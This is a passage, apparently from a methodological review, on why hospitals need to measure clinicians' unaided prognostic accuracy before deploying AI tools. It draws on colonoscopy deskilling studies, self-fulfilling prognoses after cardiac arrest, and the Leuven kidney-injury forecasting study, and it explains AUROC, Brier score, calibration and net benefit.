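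This result concerns liability rather than accuracy, because the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient came to the same harm in both versions. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' theory that reading twice should also reduce automation bias. The experiment cannot separate the effect of reading before seeing the AI's output from the effect of reading twice. It is also unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

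Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story about a missed brain bleed did not mention AI. Reading twice may therefore only cancel the extra blame for contradicting a machine. That extra blame matters for patients because it gives doctors a reason to follow advice they believe is wrong. But a first answer on file would not help a radiologist who correctly saw a bleed and then dropped the finding because the AI disagreed, since the record would show the change.

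### Training and displayed uncertainty

The ChatGPT trial had no untrained group, so there is little trial evidence on training by itself. In the selective-prediction experiment, the 78 clinicians who had used decision support in practice recovered all of their lost accuracy when the software withheld its wrong predictions. Their rate of missed treatment was 2 points above their baseline, compared with 13 points among the 181 clinicians without that experience. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not plan the study to compare the groups. The researchers suggest that formal training might stop clinicians from reading a withheld prediction as a negative result, but nobody has tested this in that setting.

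Showing a model's uncertainty can fail if a simpler signal appears beside it. Fogliato and colleagues displayed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start marked a finding as present 20% of the time when the confidence was 55–59%, and 48% of the time when it was 60–65%. A few points of confidence cannot justify such a jump, so the triangle must have influenced them well beyond what the percentage warranted. Among radiologists who had decided before seeing the AI's results, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

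The same thing could happen with a discharge tool that colours a risk of 14% green and 16% red. Colour can help, as it did in the follow-up to the ChatGPT trial, where traffic lights showed physicians how far to trust each recommendation. The triangle, in effect, gave them the answer.

### Remedies tested on prognosis

None of these experiments asked clinicians to forecast death or readmission. Clark and colleagues note that studies of explainable models in intensive care have mostly concerned those outcomes. They say these studies concentrated on how well the model predicts and which features matter, and overlooked how clinicians interact with it. The closest test with intensive-care doctors is the sepsis vignette experiment, in which explanations barely changed the doses they prescribed.

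Selective prediction would need a different rule for prognosis. A forecast of a 50% risk of death may be accurate, yet the rule based on *p* would hide it, along with most other forecasts for patients whose survival is in doubt. A prognostic tool would have to withhold a number when the probability itself is unreliable, for example when the model has learned from very few similar patients.

Having clinicians decide before they see the advice transfers more easily, because nobody needs to know which forecasts are wrong. The Amsterdam discharge pilot uses this order. If the investigators publish the results, they would show how far intensivists move their estimates towards the tool's and whether they become more accurate, but not whether estimating first is better than opening the tool straight away, because every group in the pilot estimates first.

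## Why unaided accuracy has to be measured before deployment

A hospital can't tell whether a prognostic tool has helped its clinicians unless it knows how accurate they were on their own, and it has to measure that before they start using the tool. It can measure the tool's accuracy, and the clinicians' accuracy with it, at any time after installing it.

### The change in accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases the tool gets right. On those cases, let *h1* be the clinicians' accuracy without the tool and *r1* their accuracy with it. On the cases the tool gets wrong, let *h0* and *r0* be the same two figures. Then:

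unaided accuracy = a × h1 + (1 − a) × h0

assisted accuracy = a × r1 + (1 − a) × r0

Subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of the tool:

change in accuracy = a(r1 − h1) − (1 − a)(h0 − r0)

The first term is what clinicians gain from right predictions, and the second is what they lose through wrong ones.

Suppose that on cases the tool gets right, clinicians are 80% accurate alone and 95% accurate with it, but on cases it gets wrong, they are 70% accurate alone and 40% accurate with it.

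| Share of cases the tool gets right | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 89.5% | +10.5 |
| two thirds | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0 |
| 65% | 76.5% | 75.75% | about −0.8 |

The tool breaks even when two thirds of its predictions are right, because a wrong prediction lowers accuracy by 30 points and a right one raises it by 15. In the 2023 experiment on respiratory failure, the loss was four times the gain, so one biased prediction in five was enough to cancel the benefit.

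A loss of 30 points is plausible. In the earlier eye-tracking study of mammography, *h0* was 0.71 and *r0* was 0.39 for cancers the AI had missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the study had only ten readers and that its test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors.

Now suppose the hospital starts measuring only after installation. It finds that the tool is right in 65% of cases, and that clinicians using it are right in 95% of those cases and 40% of the rest, or 76% overall. If their unaided accuracy in the two groups was 80% and 70%, as in the example, the tool has made them slightly less accurate. If it was 70% and 50%, they were right in 63% of all cases before, and the tool has improved their accuracy by almost 13 points. The assisted figures are the same either way, so collecting more of them can't show whether the tool helped. Comparing the clinicians with the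 tool can't show this either, because they outperform it by 76% to 65% even if they were more accurate without it.

The hospital also needs its own value for *a*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model from the software company Epic that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers ran it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A hospital can still discover such failures after deployment by running the model on old records, but it cannot recover *h1* and *h0* that way, because doctors rarely write their forecasts down as numbers.

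The formula scores answers as right or wrong, so it suits yes-or-no forecasts. When forecasts are given as percentages, the same comparison requires a measure of how far each estimate was from the outcome.

### Forecasts by clinicians who know the tool

Once an intensivist has seen a predicted risk of 3%, she cannot give the estimate she would have given without it. The hospital could hide the prediction for some patients, but a colleague may mention it at handover. After a thousand predictions, she will also have picked up some of the tool's patterns, such as how much its predicted risk rises for an older patient. Her supposedly unaided forecasts may then repeat the tool's mistakes.

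This makes the tool look better than it is. In the invented example, suppose this habit has lowered clinicians' unaided accuracy from 70% to 50% on the cases the tool gets wrong. A hospital that measures unaided accuracy now will calculate that the tool lowers accuracy on those cases by 10 points instead of 30. If the tool is right 65% of the time, it will seem to have raised overall accuracy by about 6 points, when it actually lowered it slightly.

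Clinicians may also learn from a tool, and a baseline measured after deployment would then be too high and hide part of the benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that learning colonoscopy with AI improved trainees' later examinations, though they assessed only six endoscopists. Without an earlier measurement, a hospital can't tell whether its clinicians' unaided accuracy has risen or fallen.

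### The Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling is a loss of unaided ability after working with automation. The best-known clinical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, in a trial that switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

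| Examinations | Share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. A hospital that began measuring after the AI was introduced would have compared the last two rows and credited the AI with a gain of about 3 points. But endoscopists found adenomas about 3 points less often with the AI than they had without it before its introduction. Either 3-point difference could be due to chance, but a hospital can calculate the second only if it measured detection before introducing the AI.

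Critics doubt that the AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of this rise to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for the patients they studied. The total workload may therefore have risen much less, but the suspension probably changed which patients came. The researchers could only partly adjust for this change, because the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

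Some of the fall also appears to have been chance. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 points, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell by 15 points among the five female endoscopists and by only 3 among the 14 male endoscopists. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

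Osmani also asks whether doctors with decades of experience can lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits. The answer matters for retraining them but makes little difference to a baseline, because accuracy measured after AI is introduced is too low in both cases.

Intensive-care specialists in Rotterdam were among those who replied to the study. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to something else. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule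 regular work with the AI switched off. In a response printed beside the letter, three of the original researchers say their study generated hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

A Norwegian trial with a different design found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced ones, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the first and last periods almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist did each examination. The three who had found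 polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the 476 final examinations.

This is reassuring, though not conclusive. The confidence interval for the experienced group allows for a fall to roughly 23% or a rise to roughly 31%, and the outcome excludes the smallest polyps. The Polish endoscopists were also still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. A hospital that tries to measure a baseline after installing a tool is in the same position as the Polish trial, because its clinicians still use the tool for other patients.

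Neither study concerns prognosis. Intensivists' skill may fade more slowly than endoscopists', or not at all, because intensivists have time to think about a patient's chances, while endoscopists have to stay alert for something that may appear for only a second.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Even a clinician whose judgement has not changed can get a misleading accuracy score if the tool has altered patients' outcomes. A self-fulfilling prognosis makes itself come true by changing treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old who remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but his death means that nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

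In another invented example, a unit has 100 patients and has so far given all of them full treatment. A new tool predicts that 40 will die and 60 will survive. With full treatment, 10 of the 40 would live and 10 of the 60 would die. An experienced doctor makes the same predictions, except that she recognises the 10 patients among the 40 who would live.

| | Everyone receives full treatment | The team withdraws life support from the 40 |
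|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 60 | 50 |
| Tool's correct forecasts | 80 | 90 |
| Doctor's correct forecasts | 90 | 80 |
| Tool's AUROC | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Ten patients have died because of the tool, and its measured accuracy has improved. The doctor was right about those ten patients, but she now appears wrong in the records. If the unit's staff first compare her accuracy with the tool's at this point, they will conclude that they should trust the tool.

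van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen under fairly ordinary conditions. One of them is affiliated with Pacmed, the company behind the Dutch discharge tool. In their simplified setting, a model uses one yes-or-no feature of the patient, and all patients previously received the same treatment. Suppose the treatment helps everyone, and a hospital now reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome. The AUROC then stays the same or rises, while the patients who lose the treatment do worse.

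Their example is radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a hospital that selects patients by expected survival stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped most. The difference in survival between the two groups then widens, which makes the model appear to discriminate better than before.

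For the same reason, a falling AUROC can be a sign that the tool is helping patients. If a unit gives extra treatment to patients at high risk and the treatment works, some of the predicted deaths do not happen, which lowers the tool's measured accuracy. A hospital that judged the tool by its accuracy alone might switch it off even though it was helping to save lives.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where the treatment had no effect. In the invented example, a tool that gave the 40 patients a 75% risk of death would have been well calibrated while everyone received full treatment. Once the team withdrew life support, all 40 died, so a calibration check would have revealed the change. It would not have revealed the cause, since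 sicker patients or a new treatment policy can also disturb calibration.

This problem is most serious in intensive care after cardiac arrest. Withdrawal of life support because of a predicted poor neurological outcome is the most common cause of death among these patients, according to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*. In the hospital records analysed in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

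Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients who died might have recovered. Of 2,391 patients comatose after cardiac arrest at one American centre, 867 died after withdrawal of life support for a poor neurological prognosis and 564 died from organ failure or another arrest. Small groups drawn from 38 experts reviewed each of these 1,431 deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if life support had continued. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more.

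The typical estimate of a patient's chance of survival was below 1%, so the 913 patients should not be counted as people who could have lived. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 cases, and all the experts did so in 18. They also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Their disagreement is more informative, because in almost half of the cases some put the chance below 1% and others did not, and the outcome can't show who was right.

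Patients who stay on life support provide a better test. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, studied 101 people in Germany who were still comatose three days after the arrest and whose teams did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong, as 5 of the 29 tested patients who went on to do well had no pupil or corneal reflexes in the first week. But no patient with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

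This suggests that careful prognosis after cardiac arrest is often right, and not only because doctors act on it. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* likewise reports no unexpected late recovery among patients who stayed on life support despite poor findings. But the German study had at most 33 good outcomes, so a true false-positive rate of nearly 10% could have produced no errors by chance. Goetze and colleagues also had to exclude 39 patients whose teams withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results resembled those of patients who did badly, but nobody can know what would have happened to them if treatment had continued.

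Clinicians' own forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, with or without software. If a team withdraws life support from patients it expects to die, its forecasts for those patients will be close to 100% accurate. A baseline measured before deployment excludes the tool's influence on outcomes but not the team's, so it may overstate the clinicians' accuracy, just as one measured after deployment may overstate the tool's. Separating the forecast from the treatment decision helps reduce this bias. In the protocol of a current trial after cardiac arrest, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside physician waits until 72 hours after randomisation to assess prognosis and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. A hospital can at least record which patients had their treatment limited and analyse them separately.

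### Objections to measuring a baseline first

The control group in a randomised trial gives a better estimate of the tool's effect than an earlier baseline does, because both groups work in the same months with similar patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour trials that randomly assign which caregivers have access to the model. But the doctors in the control group must not use the tool for other patients either. If they do, their unaided work may deteriorate, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy trials. A 6-point fall among the controls would explain less than half of the 14-point gain in one of the two trials described earlier and about two thirds of the 9-point gain in the other, though nobody has shown that such a fall occurred in either.

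Randomising whole units avoids most of this problem. An earlier baseline is still useful for checking that the control units perform as they did before the trial, and for deciding whether a trial is worth running. Many hospitals will also buy a tool without taking part in a trial, so they will have no control group.

A more serious difficulty is that baseline accuracy changes over time. Staff leave, treatments improve and the patients change, as they did in Poland when screening stopped. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced endoscopists did their final examinations on average 17 months after their first, long enough to improve through practice alone. A single old measurement therefore cannot prove that a tool caused a later change. Measuring for several months before installation would show whether accuracy was already rising or falling, and the separate audits that van de Sande and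 colleagues propose could continue those measurements afterwards. Because the later audits test clinicians who already know the tool, they can supplement the original baseline but not replace it.

Clinicians may also think harder when a researcher asks them for a forecast. The Polish researchers largely avoided this by taking their results from existing records, though they warn that the endoscopists always knew whether the AI was on. Researchers studying prognosis usually have to ask clinicians for forecasts, so the baseline may be higher than everyday accuracy, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Asking in the same way before and after installation removes much of this bias, provided that the clinicians' extra effort does not wear off in between. Asking could even change care if writing down a 5% chance of survival makes a doctor more willing to stop treatment.

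The last objection, that patients benefit from better decisions and accurate forecasts are only a means to them, is correct. The ten lives lost in the invented example show how far forecasting accuracy and good decisions can diverge. If doctors forecast well alone and even better with a tool, that does not show the tool is safe. But their scores can still explain the result of a trial that measures survival. If a tool makes no difference to survival, this may be because doctors ignored it, because they already knew what it predicted, or because they had no better treatment to offer even with a better forecast. Without a record of doctors' unaided predictions, a hospital cannot distinguish the second reason from the other two.

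## How unaided prognostic accuracy is measured

To measure unaided accuracy, researchers ask clinicians for a forecast without showing them any model's prediction, then compare it with what happens to the patient. Small differences in how they ask can change the result a lot. For example, *Machine learning versus physicians' prediction of acute kidney injury* (Flechet, Falini and colleagues, 2019), a study from Leuven, Belgium, compared doctors with the AKIpredictor, a set of models that estimate the risk of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). The study followed 252 adults admitted to five ICUs in May and June 2018, of whom 30 (12%) developed moderate or severe kidney injury within a week. Forty-three doctors made about 700 forecasts.

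### The outcome and the time horizon

Before collecting forecasts, researchers have to decide what clinicians should predict and over what period. The Leuven doctors predicted kidney injury of stage 2 or 3, on an international three-stage scale, over the next seven days. Doctors stage the injury by a rise in creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail) or a fall in urine output. Thirty patients had the outcome when either criterion counted, but only 23 did by creatinine alone, so a forecast of injury for the other seven would be right under the first definition and wrong under the second.

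The definition of the outcome also affected the model's measured accuracy, because its developers had trained it on creatinine alone. On the first morning, its AUROC was 0.94 when Flechet and colleagues defined the outcome by creatinine and 0.87 when they added urine output. That difference is larger than any gap between the doctors and the model in the main comparison, which used the broader definition.

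Death is easier to define, but the time horizon still matters. If the outcome is death in hospital, a patient who dies in a nursing home the day after a transfer counts as a survivor. A fixed horizon such as six months avoids this, but researchers then have to trace patients after they leave hospital. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, which covers 42 papers, found that the time frame appeared to affect how accurate clinicians were. For outcomes such as walking or thinking clearly, some patients die before anyone can assess them. Researchers can ask clinicians to assume that the patient survives, or they can count death as a bad outcome, but they need to tell the clinicians which.

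A hospital considering a particular tool should test how well its clinicians predict the same outcome over the same time horizon as the tool, because intensivists who predict death well may still be poor at predicting readmission within seven days.

### The moment of asking

The Leuven doctors made forecasts on admission, on the first morning and after 24 hours. Clinicians know more about a patient later, but by then some patients already have the outcome and leave the analysis. Between admission and the first morning, the number of patients fell from 252 to 238 and the number who would count as cases fell from 30 to 17, so nearly all the patients who left had already developed the injury. A rise in accuracy between time points may therefore reflect a change in patients as well as better information. To find out whether doctors learn from watching a patient, researchers need forecasts for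 the same patients at different times. Dufour, Duehren and colleagues, in *Outcome Predictions at Two Time Points among Surrogates and Physicians*, surveyed the physicians and families of 100 ventilated patients for this purpose.

Because doctors can't always answer on the hour, Flechet and colleagues accepted answers from one hour before to three hours after each time point. On average, answers came 68 minutes late on admission, 140 minutes late on the first morning and 20 minutes late after 24 hours. The model used only data from before the time point, but a doctor who answered two hours later could have seen two more hours of urine output, which is an advantage in predicting this outcome.

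Asking for forecasts very early excludes some patients who die soon after admission. In *The simple observational critical care studies*, Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021) collected forecasts in Groningen within three hours of emergency ICU admission. They could not include 45 patients who died before the examination and 26 whom staff were still trying to resuscitate. Many of those deaths would have been easy to predict, so leaving them out probably makes clinicians look less accurate than they are.

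The best time to measure clinicians' baseline accuracy is when they would consult the tool. For a discharge tool, that is the morning the patient might leave, as in the Amsterdam pilot.

### Yes or no, or a percentage

In Leuven, each doctor answered the same question twice, once with yes or no and once with a percentage from 0 to 100. They also rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

A yes-or-no prediction is quick to give, but it doesn't show what level of risk the doctor counts as a yes. One doctor may say yes to any risk above 20% and another only above 60%, so they can give opposite answers about a patient whose risk they both put at 40%. Yes-or-no answers also can't be used to check calibration, because estimates of 65% and 95% both become a yes.

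Yes-or-no answers also tend to produce a lower AUROC. With only two possible answers, many pairs of patients are tied, and the formula becomes:

AUROC of yes-or-no answers = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

On admission, the Leuven doctors' yes-or-no answers had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 82%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.69. Their percentage estimates had an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROCs for yes-or-no answers and percentage estimates were about 0.86 and 0.94 on the first morning, and about 0.83 and 0.95 after 24 hours. The same doctors gave both types of answer for the same patients, so the difference comes from the form of the answer.

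The effect of yes-or-no answers is large enough to distort comparisons with models, which always produce percentages. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* reports an AUROC of 0.68 for the Groningen physicians and 0.83 for the APACHE IV score in the same patients. The physicians had answered yes or no, so part of that gap may reflect the answer format rather than their judgement. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that a scale of likelihood would have been more informative.

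It is less clear whether asking for a percentage also makes clinicians think better. The review of palliative care found that probabilities may be slightly more accurate than other formats, but only four of its papers had evidence on this. A confidence rating can't replace a percentage, because a doctor can be very confident that a patient's risk is about 50%.

### Who makes the forecast, and from what

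Treating clinicians know the most about a patient and will be the ones using the tool, but they can also change the outcome they are predicting. Flechet and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire drew doctors' attention to the kidneys and may have prevented some injuries. If it did, a doctor who predicted an injury and then prevented it would have been scored as wrong.

A clinician who is not involved in the patient's care cannot affect the outcome in this way, but knows less about the patient. In Groningen, medical and nursing students examined the patients and made forecasts without taking part in treatment. The researchers told everyone to let the student answer first, but the students sometimes knew what the nurses and physicians thought, so the three forecasts are harder to treat as independent.

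Researchers can also give clinicians a written summary or the patient's chart, which is the only practical way to have dozens of them judge the same patient. O'Brien, Aberegg and colleagues (2009), in *Results from the national sepsis practice survey*, mailed vignettes of septic shock to a random sample of critical-care specialists, with the same APACHE II score in every vignette. Invented patients have no outcomes, so such a survey can measure how much doctors disagree but not how often they are right. Charts of real patients let researchers check predictions against outcomes, but the clinicians reading them can't see how hard the patient is breathing, and must not know the outcome in advance. Bedside forecasts are therefore the better baseline for a bedside tool, though charts are useful for studying disagreement.

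Blinding was fairly easy in Leuven because Flechet and colleagues calculated the model's predictions afterwards, so doctors could not see them on a screen. But the AKIpredictor was already available online, so the blinding depended on doctors not looking it up. Cox and colleagues likewise calculated severity scores only after their study had ended. In a hospital where clinicians see an APACHE estimate every morning, "unaided" can only mean without the new tool, and researchers should record what other predictions the clinicians saw.

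### Repeated forecasts

Researchers often collect several forecasts for each patient and many from each clinician. In *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (2023), Huang, Zhang and colleagues received 2,155 questionnaires from 18 physicians in Shanghai, about 120 from each. The answers concern only 312 patients, so if one patient unexpectedly dies, about seven physicians are wrong at once. The result also depends heavily on the 18 physicians, and two unusually good forecasters among them would noticeably raise the average. An analysis that treats the 2,155 answers as independent therefore makes the result look far more precise than it is.

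Asking for predictions every day gives long-stay patients extra weight. *Power and limitations of daily prognostications of death* reports more than 6,000 predictions from doctors and nurses, who were asked each day whether each of 560 patients would leave hospital alive. In such a study, a patient who stays for 20 days counts 20 times as much as one who stays for a day, unless the researchers correct for it.

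A clinician's second forecast for a patient is not independent of the first. Poses, Bekes and colleagues (1990), in *What Difference Do Two Days Make?*, studied successive estimates for 269 ICU patients and described them as having inertia. Clinicians may have anchored on their earlier estimates, or they may have reasonably judged that little had changed in two days.

When a patient had several forecasts at the same time, Flechet and colleagues averaged the percentages. On the first morning they had 394 forecasts for 187 patients, about two each. Averaging is a fair way to measure the team's opinion, but the average of two doctors' forecasts is usually more accurate than either forecast alone. The published AUROCs may therefore overstate the accuracy of the single doctor who will later use the tool.

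### Treatment limits and missing answers

Patients whose treatment the team limits need separate analysis, because their prognosis can be self-fulfilling. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die, 8 of them after the team withdrew life support and 12 despite full treatment. If the doctors predicted all 8 of the deaths after withdrawal and 4 of the other 12, their sensitivity is 60% for all patients but 33% for those who received full treatment. Reporting both figures gives readers an idea of how much the decisions to stop treatment affect the result, though neither figure is the true sensitivity. The separate analysis requires a record of when each limit began and, ideally, whether the forecast came before or after it. Cox and colleagues did not report withdrawal of treatment, and suggest that future studies should.

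Many forecasts were missing in the Leuven study. All but 12 patients had at least one, but doctors gave a forecast for only 120 of 252 patients on admission, 187 of 238 on the first morning and 89 of 195 after 24 hours. The researchers had also excluded 58 patients whose forecasts would all have been due during on-call hours, when no research staff were there to hand out the questionnaires. As a result, most patients in the study (61%) had planned admissions, often after heart surgery. These patients tend to be less ill than emergency admissions, which Flechet and colleagues think may explain the low rate of kidney injury.

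In Groningen, the students answered for every patient, the nurses for 86% and the physicians for 61%. Cox and colleagues found no significant differences in illness between patients with and without a physician's answer. This is somewhat reassuring, but a severity score can't capture everything that keeps a doctor too busy to answer. The doctor may have been busy with that same patient, and the case may have been one of the hardest to predict.

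### How many patients a study needs

The number of patients with the outcome limits precision more than the total number of patients does. Flechet and colleagues did not calculate a required sample size because they knew of no earlier study of doctors' predictions of kidney injury to base it on. Their published percentages for the first morning are consistent with 13 cases of kidney injury among 187 patients, of which the doctors predicted 11. The percentages after 24 hours are consistent with 8 cases among 89 patients, of which the doctors predicted 6. Predicting one more of those 8 cases would have raised the sensitivity from 75% to 88%.

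The doctors' AUROC on admission had a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.92, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent forecasting. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to a width of 0.10 would take about five times as many patients, or more than 600 with a forecast. The five units would need almost a year to collect that many admission forecasts at their previous rate. A single unit may have to choose a more common outcome or join with other hospitals.

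### Doctors against the AKIpredictor

| AUROC | Admission | First morning | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with both predictions | 120 | 187 | 89 |
| All doctors | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| AKIpredictor | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Junior doctors | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Senior doctors | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Forecasts with low or medium confidence | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Forecasts with high confidence | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

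The doctors ranked patients slightly better than the model each time, but none of the differences was statistically significant (P = 0.25, 0.27 and 0.09). There were too few cases to conclude that the two are equally good. The doctors also had two advantages besides the extra time. The model's developers had not trained it to predict a fall in urine output, and after 24 hours the researchers had to use a version built to predict kidney injury of any stage, because no version for stages 2 and 3 existed.

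Senior doctors did better than juniors at every time point, but the two groups did not forecast for exactly the same patients, so easier cases could explain some of the gap. Flechet and colleagues also conclude that doctors performed worse when they were less sure. This held on admission and after 24 hours, but confidence made no difference on the first morning, when doctors made most of their forecasts.

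The doctors also overestimated the risk of kidney injury, which does not affect an AUROC. A hospital that looked only at the AUROCs would miss this and might conclude that its doctors do not need the model.

### Percentage correct, the Brier score and calibration

The percentage of correct answers is as misleading for kidney injury as it is for readmission. The Leuven doctors' answers at admission had a sensitivity of 55%, a specificity of 82% and a positive predictive value (the share of yes answers that came true) of 33%, which together imply that about 14% of the patients developed the injury. The doctors were therefore right about 78% of patients. Answering no for every patient would have been right for about 86% but would have identified no cases. Huang and colleagues report that their physicians were right in 90.1% of forecasts, which means little without the share of patients who survived.

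For percentages, the usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the predicted probability, and *o* is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast of death adds 0.04 to the sum if the patient dies and 0.64 if the patient survives. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

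A Brier score means little without the outcome rate. If a share π of patients has the outcome, a forecaster who gives every patient a probability of π scores π(1 − π). That is 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome but only 0.09 when a tenth do, so a score of 0.12 could be good in one unit and poor in another.

Calibration needs its own check. The crudest one compares the average forecast with the share of patients who had the outcome:

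average error = mean predicted probability − observed frequency

An average error of zero is easy to misread. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 patients in palliative care, found that doctors put the average chance of living more than one day at 95.5%, and 97.5% of patients did. As its authors point out, such a result says little about individual patients. Doctors who gave 95.5% to every single patient would have had the same average. Researchers therefore group patients by predicted risk and compare the forecast with the observed frequency in each group. With a few hundred patients they can fit a line instead:

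log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log odds of the prediction

Perfect calibration gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A slope *b* below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, with low risks estimated too low and high risks too high.

The measures can disagree, as the invented intensivist from the first section illustrates. This intensivist assesses 100 patients before discharge and always estimates twice the true risk. Nine of the 100 return or die. The last column is the net benefit of keeping every patient whose estimated risk is above 15%.

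| Forecaster | AUROC | Expected cases (9 occur) | Brier score | Net benefit at 15%, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensivist who doubles the risk | 0.79 | 18 | 0.090 | 0.6 |
| Colleague who gives the true risk | 0.79 | 9 | 0.070 | 2.9 |
| Someone who gives everyone 9% | 0.50 | 9 | 0.082 | 0 |

The intensivist has the same AUROC as her colleague, but her Brier score is worse than that of someone who cannot tell the patients apart. Her net benefit is slightly higher than that person's but far lower than her colleague's.

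### Net benefit

Net benefit scores the decisions that follow from a forecast. Someone first has to choose a threshold *t*, the risk above which the team would act. The formula is:

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP is the number of true positives, patients the team treats who would otherwise have had the outcome. FP is the number of false positives, patients the team treats unnecessarily. The last term weights false positives relative to true positives. A doctor who would act at a risk of 20% is willing to treat four patients unnecessarily to treat one who needs it, so each false positive subtracts a quarter of a true positive (0.2/0.8). At a threshold of 50%, the two have equal weight.

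To be useful, a forecast has to do better than both treating everyone and treating no one. The Leuven doctors' yes-or-no predictions on admission can be tested against both policies. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 140 develop kidney injury, the doctors would predict kidney injury in 77 of those 140 and in 155 of the other 860.

| Policy at a 20% threshold | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 | Net benefit |
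|---|---|---|---|
| Treat when the doctor says yes | 77 | 155 | 0.077 − 0.155 × 0.25 = 0.038 |
| Treat everyone | 140 | 860 | 0.140 − 0.860 × 0.25 = −0.075 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting on the doctors' predictions has the same net benefit as finding 38 cases per 1,000 patients without treating anyone unnecessarily. Treating everyone does more harm than good at this threshold. The figure of 38 is approximate because the published percentages for admission do not quite agree. The negative predictive value (the share of "no" answers that were correct) was 94%, which implies an outcome rate nearer 10%. At that rate, the net benefit falls to about 15 cases per 1,000, which is still better than treating everyone or treating no one.

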